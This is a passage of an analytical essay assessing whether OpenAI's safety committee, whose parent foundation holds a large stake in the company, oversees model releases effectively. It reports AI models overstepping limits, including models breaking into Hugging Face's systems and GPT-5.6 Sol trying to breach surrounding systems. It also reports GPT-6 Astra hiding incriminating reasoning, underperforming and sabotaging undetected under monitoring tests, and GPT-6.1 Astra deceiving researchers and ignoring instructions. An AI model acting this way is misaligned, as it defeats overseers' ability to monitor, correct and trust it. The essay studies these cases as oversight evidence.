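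The employees gave different accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

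Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, but what the remaining employees believe matters more to the committee. If the three did break the rules and their colleagues know exactly how, the dismissals might only make people more careful with confidential documents. But if their colleagues have to guess, some may decide that it is safer not to report a problem at all.

The letter is limited evidence that this has happened. Korbak and colleagues had a stake in how people saw their dismissals, and they named no warning that had failed to reach the committee. They also wrote that Balesni had been talking with board members and senior executives about commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, so at least one safety employee had been able to talk to directors before the dismissals. But employees who were now afraid to speak would be unlikely to say so in public.

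The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The committee could also ask to see the evidence behind the dismissals, interview the three, and give employees a confidential way to contact it without going through their managers. Whatever the truth about this dispute, employees' silence would weaken an overseer equally with or without a $200 billion endowment.

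### Telling these explanations apart

A large sale of the Foundation's shares would be one of the best ways to test whether the endowment affects the committee's decisions. If the committee then became stricter about models with similar test results, the endowment was probably part of the problem. If nothing changed, the other explanations would look stronger. The sale would ideally happen well before or after the stock market listing, because a listing would also change the pressure from employees and investors.

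The members' individual votes would also help distinguish the endowment's influence from that of a seat on the company's board. The endowment gives all five members the same reason to approve a model, but only three of them are directors of the company. If those three repeatedly wanted to release models that Kolter and Christiano wanted to delay, their company board seats would be a likelier cause than the Foundation's shares. But Kolter and Christiano are also the committee's AI researchers, and might disagree with the others because they understand the risks better. Adding a member with no technical background and no seat on the company's board would make the comparison more informative.

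Researchers could also look at when the committee was more lenient. If it was more lenient just before employees were due to sell shares, its members may have been worried about the staff, whereas leniency just before the Foundation's own sales would suggest concern for the endowment. This comparison would work only if the two kinds of sale happened at different times.

To test whether poor information was to blame, someone would need to compare the papers the committee received with what the company's safety staff knew. If the papers left out a serious danger, the approval would be weak evidence of the members' motives. If the members knew about the danger and approved the model anyway, a lack of staff would do little to explain their decision. If delays became more common after the Foundation hired its own testers, while its stake stayed the same, that would also suggest that poor information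 had been the problem.

Even that result wouldn't fully rule out the endowment's influence, because the endowment might also explain why the Foundation hadn't hired testers sooner. Records of the Foundation's early staffing decisions could show whether it considered hiring oversight staff when it hired grantmakers and, if so, why it decided against it.

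## What OpenAI's committee has done with its veto

The committee has held its veto since September 2024, so there is now some evidence on whether the endowment makes its members lenient. If it does, we would expect them to intervene rarely and late, and mostly when a delay costs little, whereas members guided by the mission would sometimes impose delays that cost OpenAI Group a lot of money.

How much a delay cost the company is better evidence of whether the committee is biased than how many delays there were. Even a lenient committee would hold back a model that kept deleting customers' files, because selling it would hurt the company. It would be much stronger evidence against bias if the committee overrode management and gave up revenue to protect people who own no shares. None of OpenAI's best-known decisions clearly fits that description.

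### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also asked for information before its final review many other times, which delayed the model too. He said nobody had pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial in a live blog, also reported the two formal delays.

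Neither account names the models or gives the length or cost of the delays. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it lacked details about when and why the committee had used its powers.

Kolter was under oath, so he is unlikely to have invented the delays. But OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had betrayed its charitable purpose, which gave him a reason to make the committee sound active.

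The delays may also predate the Foundation's large stake. Kolter testified about 20 months after the committee gained its powers. For the first 13 of those months, before the restructuring, the nonprofit had much less to lose from a delay. If both delays happened in that period, they are poor evidence of how the members behave when the Foundation has an endowment worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

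Managers may not have pushed back because they respected the committee's authority, agreed that the models weren't ready, or thought the delays did the company little harm. Somebody would probably have objected if the committee had held back a flagship model for three months, so this part of the testimony slightly favours the last explanation.

Asking for more data is a sensible way for the committee to intervene. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, and a few part-time directors can read only a fraction of what they produce. Asking for data is also the most comfortable way to delay a model, because nobody has to accuse a colleague of recklessness and the company can end the delay by answering. The committee would face a harder decision if its members still thought a model too dangerous after the company had answered all their questions. Reports of Kolter's testimony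 don't show whether this has ever happened.

OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that the committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released in 2024. The company also promised both groups regular reports on later models, including findings from monitoring after release. Those reports could help members notice when they had been too lenient, if the problems were visible.

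### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff noticed some warning signs in the weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Not For Private Gain didn't know whether anyone had told the committee about them.

A veto over releases couldn't have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. The committee's other powers might have, because they also cover model development. If its approval right is read broadly, the members could have refused to let the company resume testing in early July, after the models had crashed an internal server. But the contract that defines this right is unpublished, and the members could have acted only if someone had told them there was a decision to make.

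OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. If the members had known about the earlier warnings, they were now overseeing an inquiry into events they had failed to stop. If they hadn't known, the inquiry needed to examine why the company hadn't told them. METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, published a separate investigation in August, so the public didn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

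OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company also paused some frontier training for two weeks to make its systems more secure, then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on August 28, more than five weeks after disclosing the break-in.

OpenAI's statement attributes these decisions only to "we" and doesn't mention the committee. The usual procedure suggests that management made them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees the result. The committee's members may still have asked for the pause privately.

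The slowdown must have been expensive. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that it affected GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship, and its planned successors. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

The pause is some evidence that OpenAI will give up money for safety, but weak evidence that the mission was the reason. An owner that cared only about the value of its shares might have wanted the same pause, because the models had broken into OpenAI's own systems too.

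The break-in isn't good evidence that the endowment corrupts oversight either. Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, though it calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of the three. Neither company belongs to a charity with a fortune in its shares.

### The approval of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on its own tests, it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level, and it released the model two days later. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without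 a person guiding each step.

The framework allows the release of such a model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development too. OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra for hacking and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI reported these results and precautions:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get prohibited hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one in twelve still got past the model itself, though the company had further safeguards outside it.
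- In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never tried.
- Only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.
- Automatic monitors watched for unauthorised actions and could stop them.

Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to reveal anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and was still investigating them. Overall, it rated Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety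 and security restrictions.

Reasonable committee members could have disagreed about this evidence, because Astra seemed less likely to misbehave but the company would have found it harder to notice if it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists work by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so members could compare at least some of the company's findings with those of outside evaluators.

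The committee, however, had no written standard for the decision. The framework listed no specific safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that Astra got its rating before they were added, and describes the company's precautions as improvised. The auditors in Gujarat could at least compare a chimney's emissions with a legal limit, but OpenAI's committee had to judge whether the risk was small enough without an agreed threshold, which left plenty of room for bias.

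TechCrunch reported that the committee has the final say on such releases, but neither of OpenAI's two September statements about Astra's safety mentions the committee. The members presumably reviewed the model, since OpenAI had rated it more dangerous than any earlier one. They may have asked for the several-week delay or insisted on the limits on hacking tools, or they may equally have accepted whatever managers proposed.

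The limits show how a committee can reduce danger without using its veto. OpenAI kept Astra's riskiest abilities from most customers and sold them the rest, which presumably cost the company far less than withholding the whole model. The public was also worse off in one way, because the restrictions would stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to defend themselves, as Axios noted. A committee that regularly demanded restrictions like these could be strict and still delay very few releases.

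### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

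Of the known decisions, this comes closest to a costly veto. OpenAI gave up an upgrade to its flagship model while its rivals kept improving theirs, and GPT-6.2 did not come out until mid-November.

The cost of the cancellation is hard to estimate. The revenue shortfall reported at the end of November was about $1 billion a month, but the cancellation can't explain all of it, because customers were also disappointed with GPT-6.2. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since they reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November, compared with $852 billion in March. The valuation might have been higher with GPT-6.1, but the increase gives some reason to doubt that canceling one model costs the endowment as much as 2%.

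It is unclear whether the committee was involved. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents the decision as the company's own. Managers might have cancelled the model on their own judgement, or because they expected the committee to refuse it. The committee might also have refused it and let the company announce the decision. Less than three weeks earlier, Christiano had announced that he was joining, but the timing could easily be a coincidence.

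Even a documented veto of GPT-6.1 would be an imperfect test of whether the committee puts safety ahead of profit. Few customers want a model that lies to them and opens apps without permission, so an ordinary company might have cancelled it to protect its reputation. A better test would be a model that users loved and that always obeyed them, including the few who wanted help with a cyberattack. Blocking that model would mostly protect people other than its users, and the company would lose a popular product.

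### Christiano's appointment

Christiano published his statement on joining the board on September 9, six days after Astra's release, so he probably had no part in approving it. He estimates the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and describes these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. They mostly concern events that could happen before a release. Christiano thinks AI may be able to fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Progress could then speed up so much that researchers would have little time to make each new system safe. He also worries that companies train models to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the models to seek power and hide what they are doing.

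If he is right, a veto on release could come too late. The danger would arise while the company was training a model or using it internally for research, as the break-in at Hugging Face did on a much smaller scale. The committee would need the power to stop training, and its members would need to know what the company was running. The committee's approval right may well extend that far, but its scope is unclear.

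Christiano wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He wants outsiders to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's own work is currently hard to judge that way, because outsiders can verify that OpenAI hasn't released GPT-6.1 but not who stopped it.

The appointment is some evidence that the board does not want a compliant committee. In July, on the same day that it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI added the heads of two financial companies to both boards. Seven weeks later it recruited a researcher who publicly doubts that the company is on track to avoid catastrophe. The OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and welcomed people prepared to "challenge prevailing assumptions". But he has only one vote, and directors who sit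 on both boards apparently still hold three of the committee's five seats.

He also probably satisfies the Attorneys General's condition for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. He joined before the late October deadline, and the doubt about the word "current" in California's version seems unlikely to matter. Not For Private Gain has every reason to read the condition strictly, but it omits that word when describing it. It had also urged OpenAI to name somebody with expertise in safety oversight. In its announcement, the Foundation linked the appointment to the states' reviews but did not say that it fulfils the condition.

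### Compliance with the Attorneys General's conditions

Shortly before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI against 20 commitments from the restructuring. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed that it was complying with another eight. It rated three potentially noncompliant and one partially compliant, and left the other three open. These findings bear most directly on the veto:

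| Commitment | Finding in early September 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The committee can require safeguards or halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| The committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | The committee still exists, but the contract is unpublished |
| The committee's chair isn't a director of OpenAI Group | Presumed compliant | Kolter remains chair |
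| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face break-in and other incidents |
| OpenAI Group supplies the staff and resources the Foundation needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known oversight staff |
| Most directors of OpenAI Group are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' commercial ties |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Nobody appointed yet |

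The finding on the mission-only rule goes further than the evidence. A company can make a terrible safety mistake without thinking about money. The rule also binds directors, but employees apparently gave the advice in June that there was no need to stop the test. Proving a breach would require evidence that a director had weighed revenue against safety. Repeated incidents don't show that, but they are a good reason to look for such evidence.

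The campaigners also accuse OpenAI of weakening its safety promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls this a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new policy mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to the public, for example, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law.

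Both descriptions can be accurate. California can penalise a company for breaking the policy it publishes under state law, so OpenAI has a legal reason to promise less in that document. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in about every ten minutes at its current revenue. A fine of that size would hardly affect a decision about a flagship model, but a public finding that the company had broken its own rules might.

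OpenAI has answered some criticisms. It disputed a watchdog's claim in February that it had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In August it defended its Preparedness Framework by pointing out that the framework had guided the company in 2025, when its models were approaching the "High" level for biology. Later that month OpenAI promised to update the framework and slowed some training in the meantime. Not For Private Gain credited the company for this but objected that the update was a response to a serious incident and should have come before it.

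Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. This is reassuring about the technology but less so about management, because the company ran a dangerous test without those safeguards.

Enforcement happens mostly in private. The Attorneys General's offices are supposed to meet regularly with OpenAI's leaders, but Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how often they meet or what they discuss. The states can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, so they don't need their own AI researchers to examine a release. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging deceptive practices and harm to Floridians, but Florida is not a party to the agreements that protect the veto.

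### The annual mission report

OpenAI Group also promised to report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, and OpenAI hadn't published one by early September. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover eight topics, including when the committee had delayed models, what the company told the committee about the incidents before the break-in, and what the committee did in response.

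The campaigners also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. Such a contract may affect how a military uses powerful models, which sounds like a matter of safety and security, though managers could treat it as an ordinary sale. If the committee never reviewed the contract, its approval right is probably narrow.

Another request concerned the directors' divided loyalties. The report could describe when the company's interests had conflicted with the Foundation's, what the directors decided, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. If the Foundation relied on the company's lawyers for advice on whether to block the company's product, that would be a problem even if the Foundation sold its shares.

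The commitment has a weakness even if OpenAI meets it on time. The company, not the committee, writes the report, and the report's stated purpose is to demonstrate progress. Managers could meet that purpose by writing about medical grants and better safeguards. A full account of the models the committee had delayed, including any it had delayed against managers' wishes, would be far more informative, but Not For Private Gain doesn't mention one in its description of the requirement.

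### Why the record is hard to read

Two formal delays might be a lot or very few, depending on how many models the committee reviewed. Suppose a strict committee would formally delay 15% of models and a lenient one 5%, with each decision independent of the others. The chance of exactly two delays would be:

| Models reviewed | Strict committee | Lenient committee |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 2% |
| 20 | 23% | 19% |
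| 50 | 1% | 26% |

Two delays in five reviews would favour the strict committee by more than six to one. Two in 20 would be almost useless as evidence, and two in 50 would favour the lenient committee by more than 20 to one. Kolter's testimony, as reported, doesn't include the number of reviews. The percentages are invented, and the right rate of delays also depends on the models. If the company's own staff fixed every serious problem before the review, even a perfectly strict committee might have no reason to delay anything.

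A committee can also influence the company without issuing a veto. If managers expect the committee to reject a model, they may spend another month on safeguards before submitting it, or they may cancel it, as they may have done with GPT-6.1. A committee that managers fear could therefore go years without blocking anything, just as a weak one could, and only people inside the company could see whether managers had changed their plans to avoid a veto.

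Years of safe releases would also be weak evidence of whether the committee counts the stake in its decisions. In the earlier example of twenty approvals, it would very probably avoid a disaster either way.

OpenAI's choices about what to disclose may also distort the record. The company benefits from telling regulators and the public about a delay that makes it look careful, but may prefer to keep quiet about one that would worry investors or reveal a weakness to hackers. It can have legitimate reasons to withhold details of what a dangerous model can do, but those reasons are much less convincing for concealing, a year later, that the committee delayed a model by six weeks and that managers disagreed.
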